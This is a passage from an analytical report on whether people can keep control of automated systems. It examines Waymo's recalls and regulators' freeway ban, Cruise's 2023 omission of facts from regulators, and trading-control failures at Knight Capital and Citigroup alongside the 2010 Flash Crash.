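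| Power to stop | Yes, through the brake and wheel | Yes, through the brake and wheel | Yes, if the kill switch reaches every order |

Slower trading programs are easier to supervise. A trader using an execution algorithm has time to notice that it is buying too quickly. A remote assistant advising a stopped robotaxi also has time to respond. But the car has to detect that it needs help, and Uber's car did not detect the emergency until it was too late to avoid it.

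Accident investigations leave out most of the cases in which supervision works, because there is usually no crash to investigate when a driver brakes in time. But a company cannot rely on its supervisors to intervene in time when it knows that they often look away.

### What European law asks of supervisors

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while in use. These overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for signs that it is going wrong, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override it or bring it to a safe halt, with a stop button or something similar. Under the article, they should also remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy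 and the setting where it is used.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the high-risk rules, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Even then, Article 14 will not directly cover self-driving cars or algorithmic trading. Cars fall under the EU's vehicle-approval laws, although the European Commission must take Article 14 into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Algorithmic trading is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Article 14 is still a useful test because it sets out what a legislature expects a human overseer to do.

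People can meet some of Article 14's requirements. Training can teach an operator a system's limits, and engineers can build a stop button that works. The Tempe operator had both the training and the means to stop the car. The NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge about the system as a factor in the crash, and touching the brake would have switched the system off at once. But she failed to keep watching. The evidence gives less reason to expect this of anyone over a long, uneventful shift than anything else Article 14 requires. Telling people about automation bias is unlikely to change that much.

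Article 14 makes the developer mainly responsible for making oversight possible, which matters more than its list of what the overseer should be able to do. A developer who took the evidence seriously would build in alarms, allow enough time for a slow response, and make the machine stop itself when a person has no time to act. In Tempe, this would have meant keeping emergency braking available whenever the car was driving itself, even with an operator in the front seat.

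## Whether companies and regulators control driverless cars

A robotaxi has no driver to brake when the software fails. People control it mostly through decisions that the company and its regulators make before the trip and can change when something goes wrong. Waymo leads the American robotaxi business, and its recall reports give the dates of many of its decisions, so we can work out how long such changes take.

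### How a fleet runs without drivers

The quickest way to control driverless cars is to change their operational design domain, the conditions in which they are allowed to drive. Waymo can close a road to its whole fleet, or stop trips in heavy rain, without changing how the cars drive. On 20 April 2026 it learned that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, and it tightened its map and weather limits the same day, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety. In May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its robotaxis were still entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

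When a car's software can't interpret a scene, it can send a question to remote staff. In Waymo's 2024 description of this service, a worker looks through the car's outside cameras and may confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car's software can reject the suggestion. If the software misinterprets the road, it may never request help. A worker might also need ten seconds to understand the images, and a car going 65 miles per hour travels about 290 metres in that time.

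Remote staff can also fall behind when many cars need them at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, robotaxis stopped and blocked traffic. Waymo later said that many cars had requested confirmation at dark traffic lights, creating a backlog.

Waymo has to send its cars new software to change how they drive, and it usually does so remotely, even when the change counts as a recall. In US law, a recall begins when a manufacturer reports to NHTSA that its product has a safety defect, and the cars don't have to leave the road. Waymo owns all the cars affected by its recalls, so it can install the fix before it files the report and has no outside owners to notify.

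Companies must also report crashes involving automated driving systems to NHTSA. One such report, reproduced by the tracking site Platform Aeronaut as *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), lists the injuries, road type and weather, whether the car was towed, and whether it was inside its design domain. In January 2026, a crash report prompted a federal inquiry five days after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The inquiry's opening notice, NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), lists one injury. The crash-reporting requirement does not cover a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, because there is no crash.

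States issue the permits for driverless cars. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may operate cars without drivers, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry passengers. When Waymo wanted to serve a larger area, it sent the commission a passenger safety plan for approval (*Advice Letter 0004*, 2026). NHTSA, the federal regulator, issues no comparable licence, but it investigates after something has gone wrong and can press for a recall.

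### How Waymo's crashes compare with human drivers'

Waymo claims that its cars are in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and Rivers repeats this figure in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). In the peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, explain how such a comparison works. The paper covers trips without a human driver through January 2025.

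Kusano and colleagues took crash data from Waymo's reports to NHTSA and mileage data from the company. Their human benchmark used crash records from the places where Waymo operated, matched to similar vehicles and roads. They counted every crash a vehicle was in, regardless of who caused it, and compared crashes per million miles for eleven crash types.

Waymo's largest improvement over human drivers was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where its rate of crashes with a reported injury was 96% lower (95% confidence interval, 87% to 99%). Its rate of intersection crashes that set off an airbag was 91% lower (76% to 98%). Waymo also had significantly fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Kusano and colleagues found no crash type in which Waymo did significantly worse, though some types were too rare for a reliable comparison.

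These differences are so large that only a serious error in the benchmark could account for all of them. Such an error is possible, because police records miss many minor human crashes, which researchers then have to estimate, and because the company supplied both the analysts and the mileage. The comparison also provides little evidence about freeways. The data end ten months before Waymo's passenger service began on California freeways, which was in November 2025 according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis*.

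Deaths are too rare for a comparison of this size. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.26 per 100 million vehicle miles, the national figure for 2023. At that rate, 56.7 million miles would produce 0.7 deaths on average. A fleet exactly as deadly as the average driver would therefore have a 49% chance of getting through the whole period without one. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was below the national average, a fleet would have to drive roughly 240 million miles without any deaths:

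*miles needed = 3 ÷ (1.26 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 240 million*

The 3 is about the natural logarithm of 20, because the chance of seeing no deaths by luck has to fall to one in twenty. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation did a similar calculation in 2016. If the fleet has a fatal crash, it needs many more miles. The national average also includes rural roads and drunk drivers, so beating it would not prove that a robotaxi was safer than a sober driver in the same city.

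*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports the newspaper's own analysis of federal data. It found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew. This finding does not show whether Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers.

A low crash rate is good evidence that the cars drive well, but not that Waymo can correct them when they drive badly. Most of the incidents in the next two cases caused no crash, so they would not affect the rate.

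### The stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's software also had a rule against blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company released a version that predicted other road users' intentions differently. After that, a car waiting behind a school bus might calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on. The rule against blocking buses is usually sensible, but here it overrode a much stronger reason to stay stopped.

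Waymo described the fault in its recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025). *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) records the opening of the federal inquiry.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Most of the fleet has the new software |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drives on before the bus retracts its stop arm. Waymo later identifies this as the first known case |
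| 17 October | NHTSA opens an inquiry, prompted by media reports |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee approves an urgent software fix |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix on every affected car |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Waymo cars pass school buses again in Austin, Texas |
| 23 January | The NTSB, which also investigated the Tempe crash, opens its own inquiry |
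| 6 November | NHTSA opens a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo's monitoring picked up the case of 22 September, but its engineers recognised the pattern only in October, while investigating a rise in such events. That was between nine and 38 days after the first case. The first cars received the fix 44 days after that case, and the last received it after 56 days.

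The filing mentions no restriction on the cars in the meantime. School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides while children travelled to and from school, according to Education Week (2026). By late January the Austin district had documented 23 illegal passings, mostly with cameras on its own buses, and some of the passings happened after the recall. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

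In November 2026 NHTSA disclosed that most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. This could have happened even if the fix had greatly reduced the rate of incidents, because the period after the installation was much longer than the period before it. The installation ended 56 days after the first known case, and the recall query came 354 days later. If the fix had made no difference, about 86% of the incidents would have come after it. If it had cut the daily rate by 80%, about 56% still would have. This rough calculation ignores school holidays and the growth of the fleet, and NHTSA may have stopped counting before November 2026.

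The total number of school bus incidents would help settle the matter, but NHTSA withheld it from the public version, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026, but its cars were still passing school buses 56 days after it finished a repair meant to prevent this.

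### The closed freeway lanes

The freeway case began in Phoenix, where Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks. A month later, in the San Francisco Bay Area, others drove between the cones marking a closed lane. In its June filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said this happened because the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Wilkins (2026) covers the autumn in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quoting the later recall filing.

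| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into closed construction zones in Phoenix |
| 20 April | The Field Safety Committee begins meeting, and restricts freeway driving until it has countermeasures in place |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter lanes under construction in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
| 12 June | Waymo files a recall covering 3,871 vehicles |
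| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software; freeway trips start again from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes closed off with cones |
| 11 November | The California DMV bars Waymo from the state's freeways |
| 17 November | The DMV announces the ban; Waymo halts freeway trips nationwide |
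| 19 November | Waymo files a recall covering 4,488 vehicles |

Elliot Slade told CBS News that in one of the May incidents, he and his fiancée were riding through San Francisco when their car sped up into a construction zone, with police in pursuit. He said he thought they would die. The car eventually left the freeway and drove into a residential neighbourhood.

The June software slowed the cars when they might be in a construction zone and gave these zones more weight relative to other hazards. Waymo also let its remote staff do more to help a car that had already entered one. When the DMV banned freeway driving, it noted that the November incidents had come after both an earlier restriction and these corrections. It pointed to three cars in a closed construction zone near Burlingame and another that had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles as they slowed traffic. The agency called Waymo's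 freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety".

The ban was an amendment to Waymo's deployment permit (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), so it applied only in California. Waymo chose to stop freeway trips elsewhere. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California*). The cars could still use city streets. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn lane closures. When Rivers wrote on 30 November, the company was still working on a permanent remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

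### How long control took

On the same day as the freeway recall, Waymo filed another recall concerning police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a crash on 8 May 2026, according to *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* on the car-news site AutoSpies. A robotaxi had stopped at an officer's signal, but cross-traffic then hid the officer from view, and the car moved forward into another vehicle. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms that Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November.

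The table below counts days from the first known incident in each case. "Restrict" means limiting where or when the cars drove, and "fix" means installing new software on every affected car.

| Case | Days to notice | Days to restrict | Days to fix | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, from 22 September 2025 | 9 to 38 | No restriction in the filing | 56 | More passings by January |
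| Phoenix freeways, from 11 April 2026 | 9 | 9 or slightly more | Countermeasures, at an unstated date | Seven entries in the Bay Area on 18 May |
| Bay Area freeways, from 18 May | 1 | 1 | 42 | Eight incidents from October |
| Autumn freeways, from 1 October at the earliest | Up to 36 | Up to 36 for Waymo's own limits; up to 41 for the ban | No permanent fix by 30 November | Freeway trips still suspended |
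| Police hand signals, from 8 May | Unknown | No known restriction | 182 | No reported repeat |

How quickly Waymo responded seems to have depended on how close together the errors were. After seven cars entered closed lanes in one day, Waymo imposed restrictions the next day. In the autumn, eight incidents occurred over about five weeks before Waymo changed the software to limit exposure. A fault is harder to recognise when the errors are spread out, but after the June recall the company knew what to look for. It could have halted freeway trips, as it had in May, after the second or third incident and probably avoided most of the others.

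Defenders of the delegation view consider the freeway case a success. Waymo stopped freeway trips a day after the Bay Area incidents, and in November the DMV acted two days after the last three entries. Nobody had to stop the cars one by one, and no car could override the decision. Once Waymo had new software, it installed it on thousands of vehicles in 12 or 13 days, faster than any authority could retrain thousands of human drivers.

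Critics can point to how soon more incidents followed Waymo's repairs. The April countermeasures came less than a month before the next group of entries, the June software came a little over three months before the October incidents, and the limits of 6 November held for three days. Some of the later incidents may reflect new errors rather than the same error returning, since missing a sign on a ramp is different from driving between cones. That difference makes the engineers' difficulty easier to understand, but it does little to reduce the risk to construction workers.

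The two readings are more compatible than they first appear, because Waymo and the DMV had firm control over where the cars went and much weaker control over what the cars did there. They could bar the cars from freeways in a day, but in seven months they could not make them reliably stay out of closed lanes. Repairing a fleet is harder than withdrawing it because engineers have to predict how changed software will behave in scenes they have not yet seen, while a withdrawal only requires an order that the cars will follow.

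Withdrawing cars is also expensive, since trips that avoid freeways take longer and cost more. In the school-bus case, Waymo could have suspended rides near schools for a few hours on school days while it worked on the software. Judging by its filing, it kept driving, and no regulator made it stop.

These delays matter more as the fleet grows. Waymo estimated in its school-bus and June freeway recalls that 100% of the listed vehicles had the defect, because they shared the driving system. The number of listed vehicles rose 46%, from 3,067 in December 2025 to 4,488 eleven months later. If a fault causes incidents at a steady rate per car, the larger fleet will have 46% more incidents during the same delay. Waymo would have to notice and restrict faults in about a third less time to keep the number of incidents constant.

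### What happens when a company leaves something out

All these dates depend on what Waymo recorded and disclosed. Such information can be incomplete, as it was in 2023 from Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors.

On the night of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and then stopped. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over is a normal way to reach a minimal risk condition, but here it made her injuries worse.

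Cruise staff met regulators the next day and did not tell them about the dragging. They played a video of the crash, but the DMV said it had not seen the part after the car first stopped. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. The DMV obtained the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise stopped driverless trips nationwide two days later. It later admitted in a federal criminal case that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

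Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate concluded that its staff had meant to show the video without describing it, and that a poor internet connection had interrupted playback. This helps in judging the staff's intentions but matters little for judging control, because for eleven days the agency that could stop the cars lacked the fact it most needed, while the cars kept carrying passengers.

Waymo's recent cases show no comparable deception, but the public still learned some things late. The DMV's freeway ban was in force for six days before the agency announced it. Waymo filed the school-bus recall 23 days after it finished the repair, and the hand-signal recall 195 days after the crash that led to it. Parents in Austin had better information than most people because their school district had cameras on its buses. Without such outside records, a regulator may have to ask the company how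 often its repair has failed.

The freeway ban will test how well a regulator can check a repair. The DMV will lift it only when Waymo has shown that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, but the DMV has also barred Waymo from testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. Waymo plans to continue its freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, and Engadget reports that it may run them outside California. Waymo is therefore relying again on human supervisors for the hardest part of the repair, and they have to notice in time when a car is heading for the cones.

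## Whether trading firms and exchanges can stop their programs in time

A trading program is easier to block than a self-driving car, because its orders have no effect until they reach an exchange. The most useful safeguards are automatic, since a person watching a faulty program may react too late.

### The barriers an order meets

Before a program trades, the firm tests it, usually on past data and in a simulated market. EU rules also require a stress test, in which the firm's systems must cope with twice the highest volume they handled in the previous six months. The firm has to test again after any material change. According to the European Securities and Markets Authority's guidance to national regulators, *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

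Once the program is running, every order must pass the firm's pre-trade limits. The EU requires five kinds. A price collar blocks an order priced too far from the market. Three other limits cap the value of an order, the number of shares in it, and the number of messages the firm sends to the exchange. The fifth, an execution throttle, stops a program after it has repeated the same trade a set number of times. The hypothetical program that lost $8 on each round trip never exceeded its position limit, but a throttle set at 50 round trips would have stopped it in a tenth of a second, after a loss of $400.

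Some pre-trade limits are hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. Others are soft blocks, warnings that a trader can dismiss.

People and software then watch the orders that get through. EU rules require both the trader in charge of the program and a risk team independent of that trader to monitor them. Software raises alerts, but a person has to read them and decide what to do. A person usually has to trigger the kill switch too, although a firm can set it to trigger automatically when losses reach a limit.

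Exchanges also have automatic safeguards. In US shares, price bands prevent trades too far from a share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Market-wide circuit breakers halt all US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, except late in the day. If it falls 20%, the market closes until the next day. The circuit breakers halted trading four times in March 2020.

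| Barrier | What it can stop | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A faulty program, before it trades | People |
| Hard pre-trade limit | A single order, or all further orders | Software |
| Soft pre-trade limit | A single order | A trader, who can dismiss the warning |
| Live monitoring | Nothing by itself | Software raises the alert and a person responds |
| Kill switch | All of a program's or a firm's open and new orders | Usually a person |
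| Price band | Trading in one share at extreme prices | Exchange software |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | All trading in shares | Exchange software |

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its automatic router split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent these to exchanges. On 1 August the router malfunctioned. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the share markets, described what happened in its 2013 case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

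Knight was about to join a new program for small investors' orders at the New York Stock Exchange, so its engineers wrote new code for the router. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had not used since 2003 but had never deleted. The engineers also reused the marker that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg could no longer stop itself, because engineers had moved the code that counted the shares already traded in 2005, and nobody had retested it since.

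In late July, a technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, orders with the reused marker started Power Peg on the eighth server. The program kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded their completion, but that information never reached the router.

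Knight's senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening. Their monitoring tool did not display the limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The positions were in an account that collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where they came from. Engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started the old Power Peg code on those servers as well. Knight had given them no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

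In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in the shares of 154 companies. It bought $3.5 billion of shares it did not want in 80 of them and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million. In 37 of the companies, Knight accounted for over half the trading and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors got better or worse prices than they should have.

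The average loss was about $10 million a minute:

*$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second*

At that rate, a person who disconnected the router after seven seconds would have limited the loss to about $1.2 million. Knight's staff could have disconnected it from the first second, but they did not know what was wrong.

Software could have blocked the orders without that information. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions were building up, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The table shows the estimated effect of a working limit, assuming that the unwanted positions grew steadily to $6.65 billion and that Knight lost about 7 cents per dollar of those positions. The two higher limits in the table are hypothetical.

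| Limit on the total position | Time until the limit blocks orders | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $140,000 |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $6.9 million |
| $1 billion | 6 minutes 46 seconds | $69 million |
| None (what happened) | 45 minutes | $460 million |

These figures are rough because the losses probably did not grow evenly. But even a limit 500 times Knight's own would have saved the firm about $390 million.

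Knight did have automatic limits elsewhere. Some trading strategies in one of its groups shut themselves down if they lost too much, and several systems checked customers' orders before they reached the router. But nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. There was also a cap on how far an order's price could stray from the market, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening for the opening auction, including the 212 orders that caused the trouble.

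The firm had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks quoted prices based on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. The SEC criticised it for preventing only "the exact problem at hand".

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, roughly what it had lost in 70 seconds. The SEC (2013) called this its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of their access to exchanges. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

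### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Citigroup had many more barriers in place in London on 2 May 2022. The program also did what its user told it to do. A trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the one for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion.

The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), which explains its fine, describes how the trader missed the mistake. The trader checked one field on the screen, which multiplied the number of units by their price. The price feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. A box then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings at once. A final box showed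 the total, by then about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" to confirm.

| What happened to the basket | Value |
|---|---|
| The trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| The trader entered | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped | $248 billion |
| The algorithmic trading system rejected on arrival | $7 billion |
| The system suspended after trading began | $163 billion |
| Remained free to trade | $24.6 billion |
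| Citigroup sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

When a Citigroup trader mistakenly entered a much larger basket of sell orders than intended, automatic checks stopped about 94% of it. An execution algorithm spread the remaining orders over the day, which left time for someone to intervene. Citigroup still sold about 24 times as much as the trader had intended. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and the error cost Citigroup $48 million.

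The people monitoring the orders did much worse than the software. The team that normally did this was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The desk's staff were phoning other trading desks and checking the news to find out why the market was falling. A second monitoring team used software that filtered out all but eight of the alerts. That team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

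The trader finally stopped the selling after seeing an impossible risk figure at 9:07, finding the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelling the order at 9:10. Human supervision worked here, though late. The confirmation box failed more clearly. It put a human in the loop for the whole $196 billion, but the trader approved the order without understanding it well enough for the approval to serve as a check, much as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's soldier presses his button.

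One more automatic limit, a hard block on the total value of a basket, would have prevented the sales altogether. Citigroup had installed one in New York in 2013 but did not add one in London, set at $4 billion, until eleven days after the error. Staff had also weakened another safeguard, which suspended trading in a share whose price moved too far after the order arrived. They raised its threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it for more than two years.

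The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of large financial firms, fined it another £33.9 million. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), Citigroup had tested its trading systems one at a time but never tested how an order would flow through all of them. Regulators and the firm's own auditors had also repeatedly criticised its controls since 2018.

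In May of that year, Citigroup was supposed to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client at the day's closing price. An exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff noticed the rejected buy order in time to buy 2 million of the shares, but didn't notice the rejected sell order until after the closing auction. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price and cost the firm $2.7 million. The PRA notes that the monitoring screen did not rank alerts by size, so staff worked through them in sequence. Four years later, the trader's screen still listed 711 warnings without ranking them usefully.

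### What the rules require

The market access rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, dates from November 2010. It requires a broker to have controls that prevent erroneous orders and orders that exceed set credit or capital limits, for each customer and for the firm as a whole. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply.

Knight's chief executive had signed such a certificate five months before the disaster. It stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that it complied. The SEC accepted that this wording was a drafting error the chief executive had not noticed. The firm's reviewers spent much of their effort completing a list of its controls and never asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A firm can evidently complete a compliance review without finding out whether it can stop its own program.

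European law is more detailed. Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have resilient systems and to set limits that keep incorrect orders from reaching the market, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ESMA announces intention to publish guidance on algorithmic pre-trade controls*. RTS 6, a technical standard that fills in the details, has an article on kill functions that requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange it is connected to. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from. Knight's staff could not do this quickly for the positions on their screens.

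ESMA's 2026 briefing explains how regulators should apply these rules. ESMA expects firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order so that a program cannot loop, a check that would have stopped Knight's Power Peg. Traders should not be able to override a hard block or get round it by splitting an order. ESMA also recommends that dismissing a soft block should take some effort, such as retyping the order's details. If Citigroup's trader had had to retype the value of the basket, someone might have noticed the mistake before any shares were sold.

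A firm that rents trading software from a supplier is still responsible for it and must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. The rules also apply when a trader approves an order before it goes out, because the order counts as algorithmic trading if an algorithm chose its price, timing or size.

There is little evidence on how well firms comply. In 2024, ESMA and national regulators reviewed pre-trade controls across the EU in response to the 2022 Nordic flash crash. ESMA reports that most firms had built these controls into their trading, but that their methods for setting and governing them often differed and were "not always robust". Its briefing does not give the number of firms that fell short. The briefing is not binding (ESMA, 2026), but the underlying rules are.

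*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) examined the regulatory filings of 75 large American money managers that disclosed using AI and found that only 24 reported a formal policy for governing it. A firm without such a policy may still have a kill switch. The paper also reports that 88% of finance professionals surveyed had no working framework for AI agents, but this figure deserves little weight because it comes from a LinkedIn poll in which people chose to take part. More usefully, the paper points out that pre-trade limits restrict what a program may do but don't show whether its way of choosing trades has drifted since the firm tested it.

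### When no single firm is at fault

All these rules make each firm responsible for its own orders. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, although no firm had lost control of its program in the way Knight later did. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

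Investors were already nervous about economic news from Europe. In the early afternoon, an investment firm decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth over $4 billion, to protect its shareholdings. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the firm used an algorithm that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

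That rule works well if high volume means that there are many buyers. Suppose, with invented figures, that traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute and the algorithm sells 900 in the next. If fast traders start passing the same contracts among themselves and volume rises to 30,000, the algorithm sells 2,700, although nobody new wants to buy and hold them.

In the flash crash, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the first E-Mini contracts and soon began selling them on. The price fell about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44. The official report called the next stage a "hot potato" effect, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, these traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all the trading, but as a group bought only about 200 more than they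 sold. A limit on the size of their positions would therefore have prevented almost none of this trading.

By 2:45 the large sell program had sold about 35,000 contracts, according to a passage from the report reprinted in Mother Jones (2010). Investors selling for longer-term reasons, including this firm, had sold over 80,000, while investors on the other side had bought only about 50,000.

At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The exchange had designed the pause to interrupt a cascade of falling prices. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and when trading resumed the price stabilised and then began to recover. The timing makes it likely that the pause caused the recovery, though one episode is not proof. Few people could have diagnosed the problem in five seconds, so the pause presumably helped by giving other programs, and the orders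 of slower investors, time to reach the market.

The pause covered only the futures. Traders who profit from price gaps between markets had been buying the cheap futures and selling shares, which spread the fall to the share market. Trading in many individual shares broke down even as the futures recovered. Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

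### Who or what caused the Flash Crash

The CFTC and SEC staff put the large sell program at the start of the chain of events. But Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". He pointed to the nervous market, the shortage of buyers that afternoon, and the links that carried the shock from one market to another.

In *The Flash Crash*, the economists Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used records of every E-mini trade. In a 2014 version, they concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants when everyone wanted to trade at once. In the version published in 2017, they emphasise that the most active fast traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. So these traders did not panic, but they did not step in to absorb the selling either. Their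 programs seem to have worked that afternoon much as they had on the three previous days.

Newspapers reported in 2010 that the official investigation had found no manipulation. A fourth explanation emerged in 2015, when US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty to this practice, called spoofing, in 2016. How much his orders contributed to the fall remains disputed.

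These accounts are partly compatible, since a nervous market, a crude sell program, false orders and the normal behaviour of fast traders could all have pushed prices down. But they imply different remedies. If the sell program was decisive, the firm running it could have prevented most of the damage by setting it to stop selling once the price had fallen by, say, 2%. If the fast traders' normal behaviour was enough to turn a large sale into a crash, working limits and kill switches at every firm might not have prevented it, because no firm would have seen a fault in its own program.

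### How far automatic limits go

In Citigroup's failure, automatic limits stopped $248 billion of orders before any shares were sold, while the firm's monitoring teams stopped nothing. At Knight, staff watched losses build up that a working limit could have ended in under a second. These cases support the view that people can keep control of programs too fast for them to supervise, as long as they set limits beforehand that can block orders automatically.

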